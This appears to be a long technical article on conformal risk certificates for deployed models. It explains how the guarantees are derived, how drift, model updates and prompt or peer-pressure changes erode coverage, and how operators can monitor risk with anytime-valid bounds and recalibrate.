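# When Conformal Risk Certificates Expire: Monitoring Validity Under Drift and Deciding When to Recalibrate

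## What a conformal risk certificate promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that guarantees a limit on a predictive model's error rate without assuming anything about how the model works. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it starting in the late 1990s. The model returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single answer, and the user chooses beforehand how often the true answer may fall outside the set. Data with known answers determine how large the sets have to be. The guarantee holds for new cases as long as they resemble those data and the system stays the same. A conformal risk certificate is a statement of this kind about a system in use. It specifies the system, an upper limit on its risk, and the conditions under which that limit holds.

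Suppose a classifier sorts written requests to a large company into categories such as billing, delivery and broken products. For each request, it returns a set of possible categories. The operator accepts that the set will omit the true category in 10% of cases, and has 1,000 past requests with known categories to work out how large the sets must be. Once the system is running, 500 requests arrive each day. The operator picks 50 of them at random, and a clerk establishes their true categories. Because the choice is random, the 50 can represent the other 450, which they would do poorly if the clerk checked only requests that had led to a complaint.

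### From labelled cases to a threshold

A loss is a number that measures how wrong one output of the system is, and the operator has to choose it in advance. The simplest is the miss loss, which is 1 if the true category is missing from the returned set and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss on a new case, which for the miss loss is the probability of a miss. The target level α is the risk at which the operator calibrates, here 0.10. The calibration set is the 1,000 labelled requests, which the developers must have kept out of training because a model usually fits its training data better than new data.

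Calibration works on a score s(x, y), which is larger the worse category y fits request x. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to y will do. Split conformal prediction (split, because training and calibration use separate data) then takes four steps, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in general form:

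1. Compute the score of the true category for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For each new request, return every category whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, the product in step 3 is 900.9, so k = 901. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, and 99 calibration cases lie above it.

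This carries over to the next request if it and the calibration requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite list. Suppose that the 1,000 calibration requests and one new request are exchangeable and that no two scores tie. The new request's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the joint ranking. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it takes one of the first 901 places, which has probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties can only raise this probability.

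A bad model gets the same 90% guarantee as a good one, but its prediction sets are large and may list nearly every category. This is why Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, even though every choice gives a valid guarantee.

Many systems need a finer loss than hit or miss. A program that marks tumours in medical images, for instance, can find most of a tumour and overlook an edge of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that never exceeds some bound B and never increases as the sets grow. Let λ be the setting that controls the size of the sets, with larger λ giving larger sets. The procedure is short:

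1. For each λ, compute R̂(λ), the average loss over the n calibration cases.
2. Deploy the smallest λ for which n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.
3. If no λ qualifies, deploy the largest one, which the method requires to have a loss of at most α on every case.

The left-hand side of the inequality is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the unseen case has the largest possible loss. To see why that is enough, suppose an operator also knew the new case's loss at every λ and could pick λ′, the smallest setting at which the average over all n + 1 cases is at most α. λ′ depends only on which n + 1 cases are in the collection, not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any member of the collection, so its expected loss at λ′ equals the collection's average, which is at most α.

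A real operator does not know the new loss and uses B instead. Any λ that passes this stricter test also passes the imaginary operator's test, so the deployed setting, λ̂, is at least as large as λ′. Since the loss cannot increase with λ, the expected loss at λ̂ is also at most α.

For the miss loss, the two procedures coincide. With B = 1 and n = 1,000, the inequality is (misses + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.10, which allows at most 99 calibration misses. The smallest λ that leaves 99 misses is the 901st smallest score.

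The guarantee depends on the condition that the loss must not rise as the sets grow. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without it, the same rule can leave some losses with an expected value arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the operator chose. A loss that penalizes large sets as well as misses can violate the condition, since enlarging a set may then increase the loss.

### The average guarantee and the high-confidence guarantee

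Both procedures bound the risk on average over calibration draws. If many operators each collected 1,000 labelled requests from the same source and set their own thresholds, their miss rates would average at most 10%. Some would draw an unusually easy batch, set the threshold too low, and miss more than 10%. The guarantee still holds as long as other operators' lower miss rates keep the average at or below 10%.

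*Conformal Risk Control* reports an experiment on images of gut polyps that shows this spread. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the system failed to mark. Each of 1,000 random splits of the data used 1,000 images for calibration at α = 0.10 and the remaining 781 to measure the risk. The mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average agreed with the theorem, but many individual splits had a measured risk above 0.10. Part of the spread comes from measuring on only 781 images, and the rest from the random choice of calibration images.

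*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that coverage (the probability that the set contains the truth) varies across calibration draws but is fixed once calibration is complete. An operator with one system has only one draw, so the effect of an unlucky draw does not average out over the following months and lasts until someone changes the threshold.

For the miss loss, this luck has an exact distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that a new request's true category has a score of at most t. If the scores vary continuously, applying F to a random score gives a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the deployed threshold is F applied to the k-th smallest calibration score, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers and follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. The miss rate is one minus the coverage and therefore follows Beta(n+1−k, k). This distribution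 depends only on n and k, not on the model or the subject matter. When scores tie, the true miss rates are the same or lower.

In the example, the miss rate follows Beta(100, 901), which has a mean of 100/1,001, just under 0.10, and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. For 95% of calibration draws, the true miss rate is between 0.082 and 0.119, and for nearly half it is above 0.10. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise distinguishes the mean of this distribution, which is all the usual conformal guarantee fixes, from its tail, which determines how often an operator gets a bad calibration.

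### The allowance, and why a monitor needs it

A high-confidence guarantee uses the tail. Choose a small probability γ with which the certificate may be wrong, and take the value that the miss rate exceeds with probability γ:

u = the (1 − γ) quantile of Beta(n+1−k, k).

This u is the allowance, a high-confidence upper bound on the risk at one realised threshold. With γ = 0.025, n = 1,000 and k = 901, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.975, 100, 901) gives u = 0.1192. The binomial distribution provides a check. The true miss rate exceeds u only if 99 or fewer of the 1,000 calibration scores landed in the top fraction u of the score distribution. The expected number there is about 119, and the chance of 99 or fewer is about 2.5%, which matches γ.

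So the operator who calibrated at 10% can state, with 97.5% confidence, that the deployed system misses at most 11.9% of requests. On 500 requests a day, that is at most 60 expected misses, compared with 50 at the 10% target. The gap shrinks slowly as the calibration set grows. At the same confidence, the allowance would be 16.4% with 100 labelled cases and 10.6% with 10,000. Before deployment, the operator should also set a risk limit, r_max, which is the highest risk they are willing to accept. If the allowance is above that limit, the certificate is not good enough, and they need more calibration data or a stricter threshold.

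The average guarantee may be enough for planning, but it is not enough for a monitor, which watches one threshold for a long time. Suppose the calibration was a little unlucky and the true miss rate is 0.112. In about one draw in ten, it will be at least this high. Even without drift, a monitor that tests whether the miss rate exceeds 0.10 will find that it does, given enough labels. After 80 days the clerk has labelled 4,000 requests, and the standard error of the measured rate has fallen to half a percentage point, so an excess of 1.2 points is clear. The monitor would raise an alarm because the miss rate is above 0.10, but drift would not be the cause. A monitor that tests against 0.119 avoids this problem, except in the 2.5% of draws where the certificate was wrong from the first day.

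Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, make this point for a monitor that works like a series of bets. They study a question-answering service whose language model draws on retrieved documents. Each labelled answer settles a small bet that the system misses more often than it should. The monitor is sound only if the bets have no expected profit while the certificate holds. A bound on the average over calibration draws cannot ensure this for the threshold in use, so they take the allowance from the Beta quantile. In one case, 100 calibration questions, α = 0.10 and 98.75% confidence give an allowance of 0.175. They also count the chance that the certificate is wrong toward the monitor's total false-alarm budget, the highest probability of ever raising a false alarm that the operator will accept.

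Another way to get high confidence is to fix the level and move the threshold. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, define a risk-controlling prediction set as one whose risk is at most α with a stated probability over the calibration draw. Their method uses the calibration losses to compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each λ, then deploys the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and every larger one. Because the true risk never increases as λ rises, the bound only has to be valid at each λ separately, and the operator need not correct for having searched many values.

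In the example, an operator who insists on 97.5% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.10 would raise the threshold from the 901st smallest score to the 919th. This leaves 81 calibration misses instead of 99, lowers the average miss rate to 8.2%, and makes the sets larger. The limit of 81 comes from the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend always using when the loss is 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest general-purpose bound, would allow only 57 misses and so make the sets larger than necessary. The Beta formula does not apply to bounded losses that take values in between, for which they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to how much the losses vary.

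High-confidence bounds are conservative and harder to explain. *Conformal Risk Control* notes that the risk under its own rule approaches α at a rate of 1/n, compared with 1/√n for high-confidence methods, and that those methods require users to pick two numbers instead of one. An operator can avoid most of these drawbacks by deploying the ordinary threshold and applying the allowance in the monitor instead. The sets then stay as small as before, and only the stated level changes.

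### What has to stay the same

The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, but the allowance requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution. Suppose, for example, that the 1,000 calibration requests and the new one are a fixed list of 1,001 requests in random order. They are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But anyone who has the list and has seen the first 1,000 requests knows the last one, so its chance of a miss is either 0 or 1, and an allowance in between is meaningless. In practice the danger is clustering. A hundred requests about a single power cut are not a hundred independent draws, and an allowance calculated as if they were will be too small.

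Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs, of the outcomes, or of the relation between them. The literature separates three forms:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays fixed: the company launches a phone app, and requests become shorter and vaguer, though any given wording still means what it did.
- Label shift is a change in how common the outcomes are while the inputs that go with each outcome look the same: a recall triples the number of requests about broken products, and each of them reads like the old ones.
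- Concept shift is a change in the relation itself: the company moves refunds from billing to delivery, so that the same request now has a different right answer.

Each kind of shift can make the calibration scores unrepresentative of new ones. Covariate shift can do this even though the model is as accurate on any given request as it was before. If clear requests get low scores and vague ones get high scores, a threshold calibrated on mostly clear requests will be too low for a stream of mostly vague ones. The effect on risk depends on the size of the shift and on which part of the score range it affects, and some shifts leave the risk unchanged or reduce it.

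### Outside the certificate from the first day

Even without drift, the certificate leaves some things out, most importantly the risk on an individual request. A 10% miss rate is an average over requests, so the clerk can infer little from it about any particular one. In general, no method can fix this without producing useless prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that if inputs vary continuously, any method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, would have to include any given answer at least 90% of the time, however absurd the answer.

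The same problem arises with subgroups, but it is easier to address. If nine requests in ten are in English and the system misses 5% of those, it can miss 55% of the others and still meet its 10% limit overall. The operator can address this by naming the groups in advance and calibrating a separate threshold for each. This requires enough data in every group, since a group with 100 calibration cases has the allowance of 0.164 computed above. An operator who wants all the groups' certificates to hold at once must also divide the error probability among them.

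The average miss rate can also fail to hold for a selected group of requests. Suppose that staff act without further checks whenever the returned set contains just one category. Those requests are not a random sample, and their miss rate may be well above 10%. The certificate also doesn't promise a run of requests without misses. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance that 20 independent requests in a row all have their true category in the set is about 12%. The miss rate in a small sample can also be well above or below the true rate. The clerk's 50 labels contain 5 misses on average, but days with 2 or 8 are quite ordinary. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the exact distribution of coverage measured on a finite sample, which accounts for randomness in both the calibration data and the test cases.

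The certificate also covers only one loss. In a brain-scan example, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to overlooking a stroke and 0.1 to overlooking a normal scan. A bound on the miss rate counts both misses equally, so all the permitted misses could be strokes. An operator who cares about the difference has to build it into the loss before calibrating.

Finally, the certificate applies to one system, meaning everything that affects the score: the model, the documents or databases it draws on, the list of permitted answers, and the scoring rule. It does not carry over to a replacement, even a better one. It can also fail if the operator compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the winner, because the operator has then used the same data to choose the model and set the threshold. Dubey and Huo simulated replacing a language model with a weaker one, with a target miss rate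 of 0.10. The new model's miss rate was 0.089 when they calibrated it on fresh questions and 0.154 when they set the threshold from the old model's scores.

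## How drift and system changes break the promise

Drift, replacing the model, and changing the text it receives along with each request can each invalidate a certificate.

### How much a change can cost

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no case could come from both. Let P be the distribution of cases (requests with their true categories) at calibration, and Q the distribution now. If the distance d between them is 0.05, then no kind of case has become more than five percentage points more or less common.

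Suppose that the system stays fixed and that its loss L lies between 0 and B. The expected value of such a loss equals the integral, over t from 0 to B, of the probability that L exceeds t. Therefore

risk under Q − risk under P = ∫₀ᴮ [Q(L > t) − P(L > t)] dt.

For each t, "the loss exceeds t" is an event, so the difference in brackets is at most d. The interval has length B, so the risk can rise by at most B × d. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give the same result for a loss between any two values A and B, where the bound is (B − A) × d.

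For the miss loss, B is 1. The operator's allowance was 0.119, so a distance of 0.05 could raise the miss rate to 0.169, or about 85 expected misses in 500 requests instead of 60. Only an unusually bad change would raise it that much. Suppose the company starts selling insurance, and 25 of the 500 daily requests are now about insurance, a category the classifier doesn't have. All 25 are misses. If they replace an ordinary mixture of old requests, the miss rate rises from 0.119 to 0.163. It reaches 0.169 only if the system would have covered every request they replaced.

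The same shift can raise the expected loss more when the maximum loss is larger. In the brain-scan example, where overlooking a stroke has a loss of 100, a distance of 0.05 could add as much as 5 to the expected loss.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a related bound for the average guarantee. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case and the i-th calibration case trade places. For ordinary conformal prediction, coverage falls short of its target by at most

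(1/(n+1)) × the sum over i of the distance between Z and Zⁱ.

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the joint distribution, so every term is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the cases are independent, each swap leaves two positions with a case from the wrong distribution, and the term is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two cases' distributions. With d = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration cases, the guarantee could weaken by up to 9.7 percentage points, allowing an average miss rate as high as 0.197.

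The direct argument gives a tighter limit of 0.15 for the same average, but it needs independent calibration cases from a single distribution. Barber and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the joint distribution, so it also covers calibration cases that depend on each other or that the operator collected while the distribution was already drifting. Farinhas and colleagues extend it from misses to any bounded loss that never increases as the sets grow.

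### Large changes that do no harm

A small distance proves that the risk has barely moved, but the risk can also stay the same when the distance is large. Suppose the company's web form starts adding a reference number to every request, and no calibration request had one. The distance is then 1, so the bound allows any miss rate up to 100%. But if the number doesn't affect the model's output, the miss rate is exactly what it was before.

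Barber and colleagues point out that the distance can be extremely large for high-dimensional data, even when the drift is in features that the model ignores. They also show that a change can be easy to detect but barely reduce coverage. In their example, the probability of a binary outcome alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. Given a long enough sequence, a statistician could tell almost with certainty that the outcomes are not exchangeable, but coverage falls by at most 4ε, which is two percentage points if ε is 0.005.

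The operator also can't establish that the distance is small by comparing inputs alone, because the distance depends on the requests' true categories as well. Moving refunds from billing to delivery, for example, changes the true categories but not the inputs. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the true distance is typically unknown. The bound is more useful for planning than for calculating the risk from data. An operator can use it to work out how high the risk could be if one request in twenty were of a new kind.

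Without further assumptions, nobody can predict the direction of the effect either. Barber and colleagues explain that coverage falls if outcomes become noisier around the model's predictions and rises if they become less noisy.

### Only the scores at the threshold matter

For a miss certificate, an exact equation can replace the bound. Coverage at the deployed threshold q is F(q), the probability that the true category's score is at most q, so

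rise in the miss rate = F_old(q) − F_new(q).

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the coverage gap as the absolute value of this difference. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also works directly with the scores, because any shift in the inputs or labels affects the guarantee through them.

Suppose the threshold q is 0.80. A true category stays in the set if a change moves its score from 0.20 to 0.60, but drops out if its score moves from 0.79 to 0.81. A change can therefore move most of the scores without adding any misses, while a slight change can add many if many scores lie just below the threshold. This applies only when the loss counts misses. If the loss can also take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour that the system overlooks, the size of the loss on each case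 matters too.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the two score distributions at any value of t. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) show that coverage cannot fall by more than this distance, because the difference at q cannot exceed the largest difference anywhere. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance, since it considers only events of the form "the score is at most t". *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to give coverage bounds that are generally tighter than those of Barber and colleagues.

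The score distance is also much easier to estimate than the distance between whole requests, because each case contributes a single number. But that number is the score of the true category, so the operator still needs labels to compute it.

### When the system changes

The equation also makes it possible to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new cases. Shihab and colleagues do this by adding and subtracting the coverage that the new model would have on the old kind of cases. With every term evaluated at the old threshold q, the loss of coverage is the sum of two parts:

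- Model drift is the coverage of the old model on old cases minus the coverage of the new model on old cases.
- Data drift is the coverage of the new model on old cases minus the coverage of the new model on new cases.

The operator can estimate model drift on the day of an update, before any new labels arrive, by scoring the 1,000 stored requests with the new model and counting how many true categories fall above the old threshold. If the count is 160 instead of 99, model drift has raised the miss rate by about six percentage points. This works only if the stored requests weren't used to train the new model. Estimating data drift requires recent labels. The two kinds of drift can also move the miss rate in opposite directions, so improvements from a better model can offset a harmful change in the requests for a while and make it harder to notice.

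Shihab and colleagues measured how coverage and accuracy change when developers keep training a model without updating its thresholds. They fine-tuned (further trained) five language models, with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, on one task after another. In seven of the eight task sequences, the model had to choose from a fixed list of answers. By the end of those seven, coverage had fallen by an average of 20.6 points from a target of 90%, while accuracy had fallen by only 5.4 points. The contrast was greatest for Llama-3 8B on a sequence of standard language tests, where coverage fell by 31 points and accuracy by 3.

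Accuracy can stay steady while coverage changes, because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first and coverage depends on how much probability the true answer gets, even when it ranks second or third. If fine-tuning makes a model more confident, its top answers may stay the same while the true answers to the questions it gets wrong lose probability and drop out of the prediction sets. In one of the experiments, changes in accuracy explained 18% of the variance in coverage changes, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance explained 89%. The 89% partly reflects how the distance and the coverage change are calculated, since both come from the same scores and the distance is an upper limit on the size of the coverage change.

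The averages over all five models are better evidence than the most dramatic single result, which comes from the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on a sentiment task, that model's coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 on MNLI, an unrelated task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. Its accuracy on MNLI changed by two points, but that accuracy was 0.30 before any fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing, so it had almost no room to fall.

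Refitting the thresholds recovered most of the lost coverage. The researchers kept 200 labelled cases per task out of training and, after each update, used the current model's scores to set a new threshold for each task. This cut the average coverage loss from 20.6 points to 1.5, with no change in accuracy. On the hardest sequence for Llama-3 8B, coverage fell by 33.1 points with the old thresholds, 5.6 with a single new threshold for all tasks, and 1.8 with separate thresholds. With separate thresholds, the loss was 4.8 points using 50 cases per task and 0.6 using 1,000. Even without drift, coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points with 50 calibration cases and 0.9 with 1,000, so much of the remaining loss may be due to chance in which cases were drawn.

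Ten methods for preserving accuracy during fine-tuning were much less effective at preserving coverage, which still fell by about 23 to 30 points on the same hardest sequence. The method that preserved accuracy best mixed 5% of the old training examples into the new ones. With it, accuracy fell by 1.7 points and coverage by 22.8 points. An operator who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss the failure of a certificate.

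A system can also change even when the model's parameters stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then asked the same kind of questions after showing the models a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. In one run, 19.8% of true answers dropped out of the prediction sets and 3.2% entered them, and the 16.6-point difference matched the measured drop in coverage. When the other models agreed on the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

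With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. These figures come from invented conversations in which the peers were unanimous. Coverage did not fall when the peers disagreed among themselves. The result matters most for systems in which several models read each other's answers before responding.

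Average coverage can also obscure a large loss on a small group of questions. In another experiment, Hu and Su pooled the four models into a single predictor and applied the pressure only to the 10% of questions on which it seemed least confident. Coverage of those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. A monitor that compared old and new questions would have found no difference, because the questions had not changed. When Hu and Su calibrated on answers given under pressure, coverage returned to 90.0%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers.

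### When the cases change

Moving a model to a new site can change almost everything about its cases at once. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tests five classifiers trained to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in Vellore, India. The classifiers were calibrated on 60 patients with a coverage target of 0.90. On 61 other patients from the same dataset, coverage was between 0.80 and 0.98. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, it was between 0.21 and 0.25.

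The share of patients with the disease was 62.5% in the Indian data and 23.7% in Boston. If that had been the only difference, the total variation distance would have been 0.388, and coverage could have fallen by at most that much. It fell by 0.57 to 0.76, and small samples can't explain the excess, so something else must have changed too. One likely cause is that the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data.

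Logistic regression's results suggest how the classifiers failed. It returned exactly one answer for each Boston patient, and its coverage was 0.237, the same as the share of patients with the disease, as would be the case if it had diagnosed kidney disease in everyone. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test because the Boston records are a small demonstration set for software development. The result shows how far coverage can fall but is little evidence of the typical drop.

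Large drops in coverage come with large changes in the scores, as the lemma requires. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, reports Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances of 0.68 to 0.96 for the tasks with catastrophic failures.

A shift can also push coverage too high. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) studied a tool that predicts how many tokens the next step will use (tokens are small units of text that determine the cost of using a language model). The tool adds a conformal safety margin to its prediction and blocks the step if the total exceeds the remaining budget. Besanson set the margin on 12,714 replies from short conversations and applied it to 29,314 from long ones. The actual cost stayed within the predicted limit 98.8% of the time, against a target of 90%.

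This change was safe but wasteful, because the tool would block steps that the budget allowed. The equivalent in the request classifier would be sets with more categories than necessary. The certificate would still hold, so a monitor for excessive risk should not raise an alarm. An operator who wants smaller sets has to check for excess coverage separately.

### How changes begin

Changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Barber and colleagues simulated sudden and gradual changes, using 2,000 cases for each and a coverage target of 90%. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly at two points, standard conformal prediction averaged 83.5% coverage, with a steep drop after each change. When the relation drifted steadily, coverage declined gradually and averaged 83.8%. The averages are almost the same, but an operator would have experienced the two failures very differently.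 Unlike a system with a fixed threshold, the simulated method kept adding new cases to its data.

Gradual drift can do as much damage as a sudden change, even if no single day brings a large shift. If the distribution of requests moves by at most 0.001 a day, it is at most 0.05 from its starting point after 50 days, and the miss rate could rise from 0.119 to 0.169.

A long average can hide recurring changes. If the miss rate is 9% for eleven months and 25% every December, the yearly average is 10.3%, which is within the allowance. Barber and colleagues saw a temporary failure in two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Coverage was well below 90% for a long stretch in the middle, when the quantity they were predicting was noisier, and then recovered. Coverage averaged 85.2% over the whole period, compared with 89.9% when they put the same data in random order.

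Operators cause many changes themselves. Any of the following can change the scores:

- Model: the operator installs a new model or fine-tunes the old one, or a supplier updates a hosted model, perhaps without notice.
- Prompt: someone rewrites the instructions that the model reads before each request.
- Retriever: the component that looks up documents for the model gets a new search method or a new collection.
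- Tool: an order database that the model consults starts to return incomplete records.
- Answers: the company adds, merges or redefines categories, so that some of the calibration labels are now wrong.

System changes usually have a known date, unlike most drift in the outside world, and the operator can log them. Improvements belong in the log too, because even a better model needs its own threshold.

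A system can also change its own inputs. Suppose half of the customers whose category the system misses write again the next day. With 50 misses a day, that is 25 repeat requests, or 5% of the daily total. If the calibration data come from before the system was in use, they contain no such requests, and the repeats alone could create a distance of 0.05. Repeat requests may also be harder to classify because they refer to earlier messages, which would lead to more misses and then more repeats.

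The system can influence the labels as well. If the clerk sees the returned set before labeling a request, she may pick a category from it even when the right one is missing. The measured miss rate would then fall while the true rate stayed the same, and collecting more such labels would not correct the error. The clerk therefore has to label each request without seeing the system's answer.

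## Monitoring the risk when outcomes are labelled

With the clerk's 50 labels a day, the operator can count misses directly. A monitor is a rule for deciding from this count whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. Before choosing a rule, the operator has to define exactly what a failure is.

### Choosing the hypothesis

A monitor tests a null hypothesis, the claim that nothing is wrong, and raises an alarm once the labels provide enough evidence against it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, allow the operator to define excessive risk in several ways:

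- Absolute limit: the risk is above a fixed number, such as 0.15.
- Rise: the risk is above its original value by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
- Ratio: the risk is above its original value by more than a given proportion, such as 10%.

A change is harmful if it pushes the risk above the chosen limit and benign otherwise, even if it is large in other respects.

The last two definitions require the original risk, which the operator doesn't know exactly. But the allowance of 0.119 is a high-confidence upper bound on it, so a test against the allowance, with no tolerance, checks whether the certificate still holds, while a test against r_max checks whether the system has become unacceptable. If r_max were 0.15, adding a tolerance of 0.031 to the allowance would give the same limit. A tolerance prevents alarms about changes too small to act on, but it also delays alarms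 about large ones.

The operator must also choose the period over which to judge the risk. The average since launch is the most stable choice, but a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the miss rate is 10% for 200 days and then jumps to 20%. Thirty days later, the clerk has labelled 11,500 requests and found about 1,300 misses, an average of 11.3%, still below the allowance. The average doesn't pass 11.9% until 48 days after the jump, although the system has missed about 100 requests a day since the jump.

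An average over the last 200 labels would exceed the allowance about a day after the jump, but it is much noisier. Even if the true miss rate stayed at 10%, the average would exceed 11.9% by chance in about one window in five.

A third choice is to test whether the expected loss at every step, given everything that came before, stays within the allowance. This matches the certificate most closely, because the allowance applies to each new request and not just to a long-run average. Under this hypothesis, a single bad week invalidates the certificate, even after a year of good results.

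### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator runs it once, on a sample of a size fixed in advance. Suppose the miss rate exactly equals the allowance, so the certificate just holds, and the operator tests each day's labels separately with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 92%.

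Testing all the labels collected so far each evening is better, because consecutive tests share most of their data. The chance of a false alarm still grows, to roughly 10% after 10 days and nearly 20% after 100. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) warns that an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable. That claim is too strong if the true risk is safely below the limit, because a cumulative test then becomes less likely to raise a false alarm as labels accumulate. But the operator doesn't know whether the risk is that low.

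Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated coin tosses that came up heads 60% of the time. At up to 100 points between the 20th and the 1,000th toss, they calculated an ordinary 90% lower confidence bound on the probability of heads. At any one point, the bound was wrong in about a tenth of the simulations, as it should be. But the share of simulations in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon rose well above a tenth.

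An operator can fix this by dividing the false-alarm budget among the tests. One valid schedule gives the i-th test a share of 6/(π²i²), and these shares add up to one. With a budget of 0.025, the test on day 100 gets only 0.0000015, so it raises an alarm only if the evidence is extremely strong. The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between the tests' data. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, it gave much looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring.

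### Comparing two confidence bounds

Those methods produce a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. A bound with this property is anytime-valid, meaning that its error probability holds however often and whenever the operator looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas use one in the following procedure:

1. Choose a bounded loss, a tolerance and a false-alarm budget δ, and split the budget into two parts, δ_S and δ_T.
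2. Before deployment, use labelled cases from the original source to calculate an upper bound U on the original risk that is wrong with probability at most δ_S.
3. After each new label, calculate an anytime-valid lower bound L_t on the deployed system's risk that has probability at most δ_T of ever being wrong.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If the risk is within the tolerated limit, L_t can exceed U plus the tolerance only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T. L_t needs to be anytime-valid because the operator keeps recalculating it, but U, the bound on the original risk, can be an ordinary bound.

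In the example, U is the allowance, which has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Allowing another 2.5% for the lower bound brings the total error budget to 5%. The operator doesn't need more labelled data for U, because the Beta formula already accounts for having set the threshold on the same 1,000 requests.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the procedure on a system that, like the request classifier, returns sets of possible categories. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10-C, which contains versions degraded by effects such as fog. The underlying model classified about 80.5% of clean images correctly. They used 1,000 images to choose sets whose miss rate would be at most 10% with 95% confidence, and another 1,000 to bound the original miss rate. The remaining images, either clean or with one of three levels of fog, served as new cases. The tolerance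 was five percentage points.

Only the heaviest fog consistently led to an alarm. The lighter levels were visible to a person, and a test for any change in the images might well have detected them, but they did not consistently reduce coverage enough to matter. With a target miss rate of 5%, the prediction sets were larger and fog reduced coverage less, though the heaviest fog still consistently led to alarms. An operator can therefore make a system more tolerant of some shifts by accepting larger sets from the beginning.

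The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the miss rate may be within the limit or there may be too few labels to show that it isn't.

Another of their experiments shows that harm is hard to judge by looking at the inputs. A small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits received digits that were blurred, shifted or overlaid with a zigzag. Only the shift in position consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the ten-point tolerance, although to a person it is arguably the least serious distortion. Retraining the network several times did not change this result.

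Tighter bounds lead to earlier alarms, and bounds that adapt to how much the losses vary need fewer labels than Hoeffding's inequality when the variation is small. In simulations with 1,000 original cases and a five-point tolerance, Podkopaev and Ramdas detected harmful shifts soonest with bounds based on betting. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on the same procedure to monitor risk when labels are scarce and predictions have to supplement them.

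### Betting against the certificate

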